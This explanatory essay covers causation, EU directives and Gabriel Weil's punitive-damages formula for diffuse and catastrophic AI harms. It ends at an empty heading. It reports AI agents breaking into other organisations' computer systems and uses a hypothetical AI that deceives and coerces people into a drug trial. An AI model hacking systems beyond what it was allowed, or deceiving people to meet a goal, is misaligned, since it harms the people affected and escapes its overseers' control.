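# Tort and product liability for AI harms with many contributors

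## Why a harm with many small causes is hard to sue for

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation for civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, such as when a driver hits a pedestrian or a factory sells a kettle that explodes. The typical case has one victim, one injury and one or two parties who might have caused it. Some harms from artificial intelligence fit that pattern. Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over users' suicides, and in those cases the victim and the product are known.

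Other harms build up from many small acts by the companies that train AI models (developers), the businesses that put the models to work (deployers) and the people who use them. Often no single act is clearly wrongful or clearly the cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain whether existing liability rules can handle such harms, partly because they are hard to trace to specific design choices and partly because so many parties share responsibility. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed remedies including new European legislation, stricter US liability for dangerous AI, and rules borrowed from drug and pollution cases. Whether any would help depends on what a claimant has to prove.

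### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary by country, but a claimant must usually identify a defendant and prove that a breach of duty or a product defect caused an injury that courts recognise.

Courts do not compensate every kind of loss. In the United States, according to an article in Lawfare, the general duty of care covers harm to people and their property, with only limited duties for reputational and emotional harm. The defendant must also be a person or a company. An AI system is not a legal person, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out, so it cannot be legally at fault or pay damages.

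Under the usual test, called but-for causation, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The claimant must show that this is more likely than not. The harm must also be a reasonably foreseeable result of the act, a requirement called proximate cause or remoteness.

What counts as a breach depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, defendants pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which US courts apply to abnormally dangerous activities, defendants pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. Product liability makes manufacturers and certain sellers pay for harm caused by a defective product. It is considered a form of strict liability, but Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that several of its central tests, such as weighing a design's risks against its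 usefulness, come close to negligence. He also notes that US law has not settled whether an AI model is a "product", although a federal court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was one. Product liability applies to products that are sold or distributed, so it does not cover harm from a model that a developer uses only internally.

In negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. For example, a claimant who complains of skipped safety tests must show that the tests would have prevented the harm. Strict liability removes this requirement, but the claimant must still prove that the defendant's system injured them, which is usually the main difficulty when a harm has many contributors.

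### Diffuse and accumulative harm

A diffuse harm is spread over many victims, many contributors or both, so that single causes are hard to trace. An accumulative harm grows from many small contributions over time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an AI catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a single abrupt event causes it, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions weaken economic and political systems over years, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

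Kasirzadeh writes about the end of civilisation, but the structure she describes could also apply to smaller harms. In her account, disruptions interact and amplify one another. When that happens, nobody can simply add up the contributions and hold each party liable for its share.

The word "diffuse" covers four separate obstacles, and a rule that removes one may leave the others standing.

The victim may not know which company's system did the damage. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a hacker who attacks a business with the help of an open model, which anybody can download and run. The business will struggle to show which model the hacker used. If the developer had offered access only through its own servers, the business might have been able to prove this from the developer's logs. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to release models openly, which is riskier,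 though under negligence the fear of being found careless gives them a reason not to.

Sometimes the source of a harm is known but its victims cannot be identified. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects applicants over fifty 10 per cent more often than a fair tool would. An audit can establish the excess, but no rejected applicant can show that the bias caused their rejection, since a fair tool would have rejected most of them too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes the same point about harms that are visible only across a population, where no individual instance supports a claim.

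A different difficulty arises when every contribution adds to the harm but none is necessary or sufficient for it. For example, thousands of AI assistants, run by hundreds of firms, might book and cancel appointments at a clinic until its booking system fails and a patient misses an urgent treatment. No one firm's assistants could have brought the system down alone, and it would still have failed if any one firm's assistants had been absent. Under the but-for test, therefore, no firm caused the harm. Legal theorists have a looser test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, reports that this test has mostly remained theoretical, while courts across many countries use the but-for test.

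Finally, there may be no injury that a court would recognise. If machine-written articles crowd out a town's local news, residents become worse informed and trust each other less. But their health and property are unharmed, so even perfect proof of who wrote what would not give them a claim.

### A hypothetical case

The following case and its numbers are invented. Three companies, A, B and C, each run a chatbot, and over a year all three give slightly misleading advice about when to see a doctor about a certain symptom. People in one region read the advice, repeat it to relatives and post it online without its source, until it has reached almost everyone there. Doctors would have expected 1,000 cases of a serious illness in the region that year, but they count 1,200, and each case costs the patient 50,000 euros. Company A has 50 per cent of chatbot use in the region, B has 30 and C has 20.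 No patient can say which company's chatbot wrote the advice that reached them.

This example assumes, in the patients' favour, that a court would find all three companies careless and that researchers have shown that the advice caused the 200 extra cases. The second assumption is a large concession. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, cite experts who distrust any relative risk below 2 because undetected bias can easily produce one. Their guide comes from the third edition of a manual for US judges. The fourth edition is the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025).

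Relative risk (RR) is the rate of illness among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people who were not. Here it is 1,200/1,000, or 1.2. Courts distinguish general causation (can this kind of advice cause the illness?) from specific causation (did it do so in this patient?). The patients have proved the first. For the second, the statistics yield a probability:

(RR − 1) / RR = 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 17 per cent

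Of the 1,200 patients, 1,000 would have fallen ill anyway, so a patient picked at random has a 200 in 1,200 chance of being one of the extra cases. For that chance to pass 50 per cent, the relative risk must exceed 2, which in this region would mean more than 2,000 cases. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, works through the example of smoking and lung cancer, where a relative risk of 20 gives a 95 per cent chance.

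Broadbent argues that the formula gives only a lower bound. Smoking may have caused a cancer even in someone whose genes would have produced one later, so a relative risk below 2 does not show that causation is improbable. This is right, but it gives the patients only limited help, because the but-for test excludes people who would have fallen ill in the same way anyway. It matters more if the advice made people ill sooner, because the figure then understates how often the exposure made a difference, as Green and colleagues explain.

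A patient must also pick a defendant. If the three chatbots were equally misleading, each company's share of use gives the chance that its system wrote the advice:

| Company | Share of use | Chance that it caused a given patient's illness | Share of the harm due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 8.3% | €5 million |
| B | 30% | 5.0% | €3 million |
| C | 20% | 3.3% | €2 million |
| All three | 100% | 16.7% | €10 million |

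The companies have caused 10 million euros of harm (200 cases at 50,000 euros each), and all 1,200 claims fail.

Better evidence about individuals might allow some of these claims to succeed. Green and colleagues describe a few courts that accept a relative risk below 2 when the claimant can rule out other causes. If genes account for half of all cases and a claimant does not carry them, a relative risk above 1.5 might be enough. At a relative risk of 1.2, however, a patient would have to rule out the causes behind more than 800 of the 1,000 expected cases.

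A more promising argument is that 1.2 is an average. The risk could have tripled for a tenth of the population, such as people on a particular medicine, and stayed the same for everyone else. Cases in that group would then have risen from 100 to 300, and each of those patients could show a two-thirds probability that the advice caused the harm. They would still not know whose advice it was. The probability that Company A, the most likely source, caused a given patient's harm is one third.

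Judges sometimes loosen the rules. Ramakrishnan collects examples, including a 1998 decision by a US appeals court, *Zuchowicz v. United States*. Under its reasoning, if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happened, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. A sympathetic judge might apply this reasoning to misleading health advice, so such suits need not always fail. But if courts applied it to every patient, they would award 60 million euros for 10 million euros of harm, because five patients in six would have been ill anyway. Green and colleagues report the same complaint about the 50 per cent threshold in general, which is that defendants pay for every case of the disease when the probability of causation is just above it, but may pay for none when it is just below. Damages scaled to that probability would avoid both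 results, but in 2011 Green and colleagues knew of no court that had adopted such a rule for toxic substances.

### The distributed-causation argument

This arithmetic does not depend on how chatbots work. The table would be the same for three publishers of unsigned leaflets. Yet much of the debate about AI and tort has been about the nature of the machines, and Lior (2024) finds in *Holding AI Accountable* that legal scholars writing on AI liability have mostly avoided causation.

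Kim argues against that emphasis. She criticizes the European Commission's preparatory work on AI legislation, in which the Commission described AI systems as autonomous, opaque and unpredictable and inferred that victims would struggle to link a harmful output to any human act. She replies that humans still have control, shared among many people, including those who choose the training data and those who design, test, install and use the model. When a brick falls on a passer-by, gravity, a flaw in the building and the walker's choice of route all contribute, but courts can still ask which human conduct mattered. Kim would treat harm involving AI as a case of multiple or uncertain causes, a problem that tort lawyers have long studied. She also wants developers to document training and operation, so that experts can estimate which of a handful of decisive factors led to a given failure.

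The technical part of Kim's argument is out of date, but her legal point still holds. She relied on the claim that machine-learning systems are deterministic and that language models only generate likely sequences of words. By 2026 AI agents were carrying out long tasks by themselves, and Nguyen and colleagues mention agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' computer systems. *Acting with AI* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will take. This makes the foreseeability requirement harder to meet, but the paper's conclusion is similar to Kim's, that dividing fault among several parties is the harder problem. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty of proof to the complexity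 of AI supply chains.

The records she calls for would help some victims more than others. If the three companies kept searchable logs, a patient who had asked a chatbot directly might be able to identify which one it was. But the logs could not show which 200 of the 1,200 patients became ill because of the advice.

Blaming an AI system can also reduce victims' compensation. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in accidents involving generative AI, and 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that a system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the affected verdicts, depending on the counting method, the jurors moved part of that blame to the victim or to the person using the AI. This is worrying for anyone who followed a chatbot's advice and did not see a doctor, since most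 courts reduce compensation by the victim's own share of fault. However, the study was an online exercise, not a trial.

### Who pays when several companies are liable

Suppose the patients overcome all this, and a court holds the three companies liable for the full 10 million euros and divides fault in proportion to use. Suppose also that Company B is bankrupt and Company C has no assets the court can reach.

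Under joint and several liability, each liable defendant may have to pay the whole of the damages. Company A pays 10 million euros and risks never recovering the others' 5 million. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so Company A pays 5 million and the patients go without the rest. The difference is larger if C is the only company the patients can recover from, because C pays 10 million under joint and several liability but only 2 million under several liability.

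Joint and several liability can be harsh on a minor contributor. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a wealthy defendant with 1 per cent of the fault who must cover almost the entire loss. Many US states therefore compromise by holding a defendant liable for the full loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, most commonly 50 or 51 per cent. Company A, with exactly 50 per cent of the fault, would owe 10 million euros in a state with a 50 per cent threshold and 5 million in a state with a 51 per cent threshold.

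## The European Union's two directives: one adopted, one withdrawn

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed two directives to help people harmed by new technology. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law. The directive on product liability became law in 2024. The Commission withdrew the other, on negligence claims over AI, in 2025. Neither would do much for most of the patients in the hypothetical case, but the withdrawn directive could have helped people with other kinds of claims.

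### Which products, companies and injuries count

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or a remote server. The preamble lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their developers as manufacturers. Lawyers in the EU therefore don't have to argue over whether an AI system is a product, as lawyers in the United States still do.

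Information is not a product, however, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. Companies A, B and C would argue that wrong medical advice is information too. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product under the old directive. The patients could answer that they are complaining about the software that keeps producing such advice. Their reading seems better, because the new directive's preamble makes manufacturers liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

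The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a model and a company builds it into a paid chatbot, victims can sue the company but not the volunteer.

Victims can sue the manufacturer of a product and the manufacturer of a defective component, such as a language model inside another company's app. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also sue its importer or authorised representative or, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product. If victims cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, they can ask a distributor, which becomes liable if it fails to name one of them or its own supplier within a month. A company that substantially modifies a product, or sells it under its own brand, counts as a manufacturer. The directive mostly does not cover deployers and users.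 For example, a clinic that uses a chatbot carelessly is not liable under it unless the clinic substantially modified the chatbot or presented it as its own.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. The patients' illness qualifies, but discrimination, invasions of privacy and pure economic loss (losing money without injury or damage to property) do not qualify by themselves. Applicants over fifty whom a biased recruitment tool rejects therefore cannot claim, and neither can a business that a hacker attacks with the help of an open model.

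### Defects and evidence

Under the 2024 directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning and its foreseeable effects on other products. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls or from a lack of safety updates. Company A therefore could not blame an update it issued after launch or something its chatbot learned later. A warning to consult a doctor would not make an otherwise defective chatbot safe.

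The patients do not have to prove carelessness, but they might still struggle to prove a defect because the advice was only slightly misleading. A court would have to decide how accurate the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to be. The patients could not win simply by showing that a later version gave better advice.

Once a patient sues and shows that the claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It may also have to compile documents that do not yet exist. A patient could use this duty to obtain Company A's chat logs. But the duty binds only defendants, so a patient who does not know which company's advice they read would need a plausible case against all three to search all the logs.

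Under the development-risk defence, a company also avoids liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. The defence looks weak for a chatbot, since anybody could have asked it about the symptom and checked the answers with a doctor. It might work better for a failure that appears only when thousands of AI agents interact. Member states may exclude the defence, within limits. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will mostly keep it.

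### When courts presume a defect or a causal link

The 2024 directive leaves the burden of proof on claimants, but a court must presume a defect or a causal link in five situations. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
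| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The presumptions of defect would not help the patients prove causation, which is their main problem. The rule on typical damage looks more promising. If a court read it generously, each of the 1,200 patients could invoke it against any chatbot they had proved defective. But the company could then cite the patients' own statistics, in which even Company A accounts for only one illness in twelve.

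The directive does not specify how strong a rebuttal must be. If a court required near-certainty, a 92 per cent probability that Company A was not responsible might not be enough, and the company could owe 60 million euros for 5 million euros of harm. Courts therefore have a good reason not to require near-certainty.

### Could 17 per cent be "likely"?

The remaining presumption applies when proof is excessively difficult. The preamble's examples of complexity include machine learning and the link between a drug or food and a disease. Claimants must give arguments for the difficulty but need not prove it, so the patients would probably meet this condition. They would then have to show that the causal link is "likely", which the directive does not define as a percentage.

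The preamble contrasts "likely" with the usual national standard of proof, which often requires a high degree of probability. In a country whose courts demand near-certainty, "likely" could mean anything above 50 per cent. But Irish courts already ask only whether a fact is more likely than not, so that reading would make the presumption useless there. If "likely" means the same across the EU and is supposed to help claimants everywhere, it must include some probabilities below 50 per cent.

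Even so, 17 per cent is probably too low, since few people would call a chance that small likely. It is also the wrong figure, because it measures the chance that any of the three chatbots caused the illness, and the claimant has to link the damage to a particular defective product. The chance that Company A's chatbot caused the illness is only 8.3 per cent.

The presumption could help patients with better evidence. Suppose again that the advice harmed only people on a particular medicine, and that one of these patients has a saved conversation showing that the advice came from Company A. The probability that the company's advice caused the illness is then 67 per cent. A court that demands near-certainty would not accept this as ordinary proof, but it should count as "likely" on any reading. If the company could not rebut the presumption, the patient would receive the full 50,000 euros. Without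 the saved conversation, the probability that Company A's advice caused the illness is one third, and the case would depend on whether "likely" can include a probability below 50 per cent.

It would help more if all three chatbots ran on one language model from a Company D and the defect lay in that model. D would then be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, whichever chatbot a patient had used. All 300 patients on the medicine could claim against D, each with a 67 per cent probability that the defect caused their illness. D might then pay 15 million euros for 10 million euros of harm, because 100 of the 300 would have been ill anyway.

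### Shared liability and time limits

Under the 2024 directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If Company B were bankrupt, its users could collect full compensation from Company D. But if the three chatbots were independent, Company A would not have to pay for illnesses that B's chatbot caused, because A would not be liable for that damage.

A company's liability does not shrink when other people, such as the relatives who passed on the advice, also contributed to the harm. A court may reduce it if the patient was also at fault. If nobody can be held liable, or the liable companies are insolvent, member states may pay victims from a compensation scheme, but they do not have to create one.

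Victims have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Regardless of what they knew, their right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. These limits could defeat claims over harm that accumulates for decades. However, a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. An update or a system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification if it changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen and makes it more dangerous.

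### From directive to national law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so. Twelve others had draft legislation, and the firm expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven more had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. If a state misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

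National versions may also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to invoke. Reed Smith notes that this may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", and the old directive covered products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May. Chatbots placed on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 rules unless their developers substantially modify them.

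The directive does not bind the United Kingdom. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened its own consultation on product liability in October 2026.

### The AI Liability Directive

The other directive concerned claims based on fault, such as negligence, which the 2024 directive leaves to national law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) aimed to help any victim, including businesses, claim for any damage that national law recognises, which could include discrimination and invasions of privacy, depending on the country. Claimants could also have used it against deployers.

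Under the articles reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, courts could have ordered the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. "High-risk" is a category in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, and it covers recruitment tools but probably not general chatbots. Victims could have asked for this evidence before suing, which would have made it easier to find the right defendant. If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

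The proposal also contained a narrow presumption of causation. In a negligence claim over AI, the defendant's fault must have affected the system's output, and the output must have harmed the claimant. Courts would have presumed the first link if the claimant proved the fault and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would also have had to find this link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant would always have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

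This would not have helped the patients, who cannot show that any chatbot's output made them ill. The rejected job applicants might have done better, because they know the output was their own rejection. If a tool produces 10 per cent more rejections than a fair one would, bias accounts for only about 9 per cent of its rejections (0.1/1.1). But the proposal required only that the fault was reasonably likely to have "influenced" the output. Biased training data might have lowered the score of every applicant over fifty, including those a fair tool would also have rejected. The provider could then have tried to rebut the presumption by showing that a corrected tool rejected the same person.

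The Commission chose not to go as far as reversing the burden of proof because it thought that might hamper innovation. It planned to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance in a review five years after the rules took effect.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Lawmakers and governments had six months to object. Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* reports that some did, but the Commission confirmed its decision. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* dates the official withdrawal to October 2025. That December, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee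 rejected proposal for legal action*.

Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". In ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, he argues that the withdrawal leaves companies facing 27 different national systems, hurting European start-ups and benefiting large technology firms. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, also warns that businesses have lost legal certainty and victims have lost protection. Voss's aide Kai Zenner says in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that the proposal would not have required companies to change how they design their systems, although they would probably have needed insurance.

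Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member who had heard from many stakeholders that existing law already covered every known case. A rejected applicant or a hacked business may indeed have some claim under national law, but the proposal was about whether they could prove it, and the 2024 directive does not help them do that.

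Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, objected that member states would have applied the directive differently. This is a fair criticism, because the proposal left the definition of fault and the standard of proof to national law and allowed states to adopt rules more favourable to victims. But it is a better argument for a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, than for having no common rules. A July 2025 study for the European Parliament concluded that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

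### The 2026 calls to revive it

The dispute resumed in 2026 after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said in an interview that lawmakers were concerned that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

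On 22 October the European Parliament debated the global governance of AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked why AI companies should escape liability when the maker of an exploding phone charger does not. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants a law that also covers the development and testing of AI.

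Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive but that national governments had been reluctant. He also pointed to the AI Act and the 2024 directive, which already cover some aspects of liability.

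Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger is weaker than her demand to cover testing. Under the 2024 directive, the maker of a defective chatbot that injures a consumer is already liable in the same way as the maker of a charger. But a developer can escape liability by proving that it neither placed the system on the market nor put it into service. A company that was only testing a model outside the EU could probably prove this. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive anyway, because it is a business.

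Kokalari's reliance on the AI Act has a different weakness. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, told Tech Policy Press that the law's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed.

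## Gabriel Weil's proposal to use US tort law against catastrophic AI risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to use liability to make AI companies more careful, whereas the EU's directives mainly aim to help victims win compensation. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) deals with disasters so large that nobody could pay for them. He proposes strict liability for dangerous AI, punitive damages (awarded on top of compensation to punish or deter) and compulsory insurance. He presented the same measures in a February 2026 Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The plan could deter some catastrophes, but it would do little about harms with many small causes because it relies on accidents that claimants can trace to a particular system.

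### Why negligence and compensation fall short

Weil starts from a negative externality, in which an AI company profits from its model while other people bear part of the risk. If the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Weil thinks US law fails to achieve this for two reasons.

A claimant in negligence must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, he expects them not to ask whether a company should have built a certain kind of AI at all. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, the claimant has no precaution to point to.

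Product liability has a similar gap, because claimants usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The American Law Institute, whose guidance judges often follow, moved away from strict liability for design defects in 1998, as AI policy writer Dean Ball explains in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*.

The other reason is that a company cannot lose more than it has. An example from Ramakrishnan shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A developer with assets of $5 billion might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1 per cent chance of the catastrophe, while comprehensive measures cost $200 million and leave a 0.1 per cent chance. The comprehensive measures reduce the expected damage by $1.8 billion, far more than the extra $190 million they cost. But they reduce the developer's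 own expected loss by only $45 million, from $50 million to $5 million, so it has no financial reason to adopt them.

Insurance increases the damages a developer can pay, but only up to a limit. Weil told the AXRP podcast that policies now top out at around $10 billion, although his paper treats losses of up to $1 trillion as insurable. Insurance also couldn't cover human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

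### What courts could do without legislation

US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. State courts could add to this category training and deploying AI systems whose abilities nobody can predict or control. Weil considers this a modest step, but he does not expect courts to take it by default, because someone would first have to persuade judges of the danger.

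Ramakrishnan sees two further obstacles. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. And under the American Law Institute's current guidance, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, so developing powerful models may soon be too common to qualify. Legislatures could override both rules.

Punitive damages would require a larger change. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let them be many times larger than compensation. Weil also knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that could have happened but did not. The prominent law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. Courts did not adopt this approach, and Weil does not expect them to adopt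 his proposal either.

Only a legislature can make insurance compulsory or change the rules on damages for a death, which in almost every state ignore the value of the life to the person who died. If courts applied those rules literally, no damages would be owed for a quick and painless human extinction. Weil prefers legislation even where it isn't required, because legislatures can set out in advance what companies will owe, whereas courts must wait for a case.

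### The damages formula

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some become seriously ill. The developer can afford to compensate them. But when it deployed the system, it could not have been confident that the system would do nothing worse. Weil would use punitive damages to make the developer pay for the risk of that worse harm.

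He sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each claimant's punitive damages, S, are:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Expected cost of harms too large to compensate |
| CP | The claimant's own compensation |
| CT | Total expected cost of harms small enough to compensate |
| EP | How far preventing the claimant's injury also reduces the catastrophic risk |
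| EA | The average of that figure over all compensable harms |

EP and EA are elasticities. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.

Suppose a deployment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, so N is $1 million. It also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that would require $10 million in compensation, so CT is $100,000. With only one kind of accident, EP and EA are equal. If the accident happens, the victims together receive punitive damages of:

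$1 million × ($10 million / $100,000) × 1 = $100 million

The developer has a 1 per cent chance of paying this, so its expected payment is $1 million, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe. If the developer halves the chance of the accident without making the catastrophe less likely, CT also halves and the award doubles to $200 million, so the expected payment is still $1 million.

The elasticities matter when there are several kinds of accident. Suppose the 1 per cent chance consists of two equally likely accidents, each requiring $10 million in compensation. In one, the system deceives people (elasticity 1), and in the other it miscalculates a dose (elasticity 0.2). The average elasticity is 0.6, so punitive damages are $167 million for the deception and $33 million for the miscalculation. The developer still expects to pay $1 million in punitive damages, but most of it is for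 the accident that reveals more about the catastrophic risk.

These results depend on Weil's definition of CT as expected harm. Later in the same post, he describes it as the harm the system has actually done. Under that description, CT would be $10 million in the first example, the award would be only $1 million, and the developer would expect to pay $10,000.

Weil's example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) has the same problem. A hundred trial participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, and the deployment had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $2 billion, so Weil awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages. This charges the developer the right amount only if the harm to the participants was certain to happen. If the chance of that harm was one in a hundred, total punitive damages would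 have to be $200 billion.

No insurer would cover such an award. If developers can pay at most $10 billion, they can be charged for a $2 billion risk only when the chance of a smaller accident is at least 20 per cent. Weil accepts the general point in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, where he says his plan would work poorly if companies expected few warning accidents. He also worries that companies might eliminate small accidents without doing much to reduce the catastrophic risk. The elasticities cannot prevent this, because they only divide the charge among accidents that happen.

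Juries would also struggle to estimate N. Weil suggests that experts test whether a model could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to cause them. The jury would then decide what a reasonable developer would have estimated when deploying the model. But small probabilities are hard to estimate, and the award is proportional to them. In the first example, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand would award $10 billion instead of $100 million.

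Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. This is true, but a regulator can require a sensible precaution without deciding whether the risk is one in ten thousand or one in a million.

### Liability or regulation

In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. According to Weil's reply, they doubted tort law could deal with very large harms. They also worried that it would adapt too slowly, that strict liability would hinder innovation and that reckless developers would ignore the threat of lawsuits.

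Weil answers that punitive damages can address very large harms and that legislation can set the rules early. To deal with reckless developers, he would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that underestimates the risk would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer. If it can neither find an affordable policy nor cover the risk from its own capital, it could not deploy the model. He argues that regulators know less than developers about how to make models safe, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax.

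His three critics also suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It requires nuclear plants to carry insurance but caps their liability, so the public bears any losses above the cap. Weil objects that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

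Ramakrishnan has since become less confident in liability. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that these capabilities were emerging and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance. Weil also accepts some regulation, so the two now disagree mostly about whether liability or regulation should come first.

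### Strict liability or negligence

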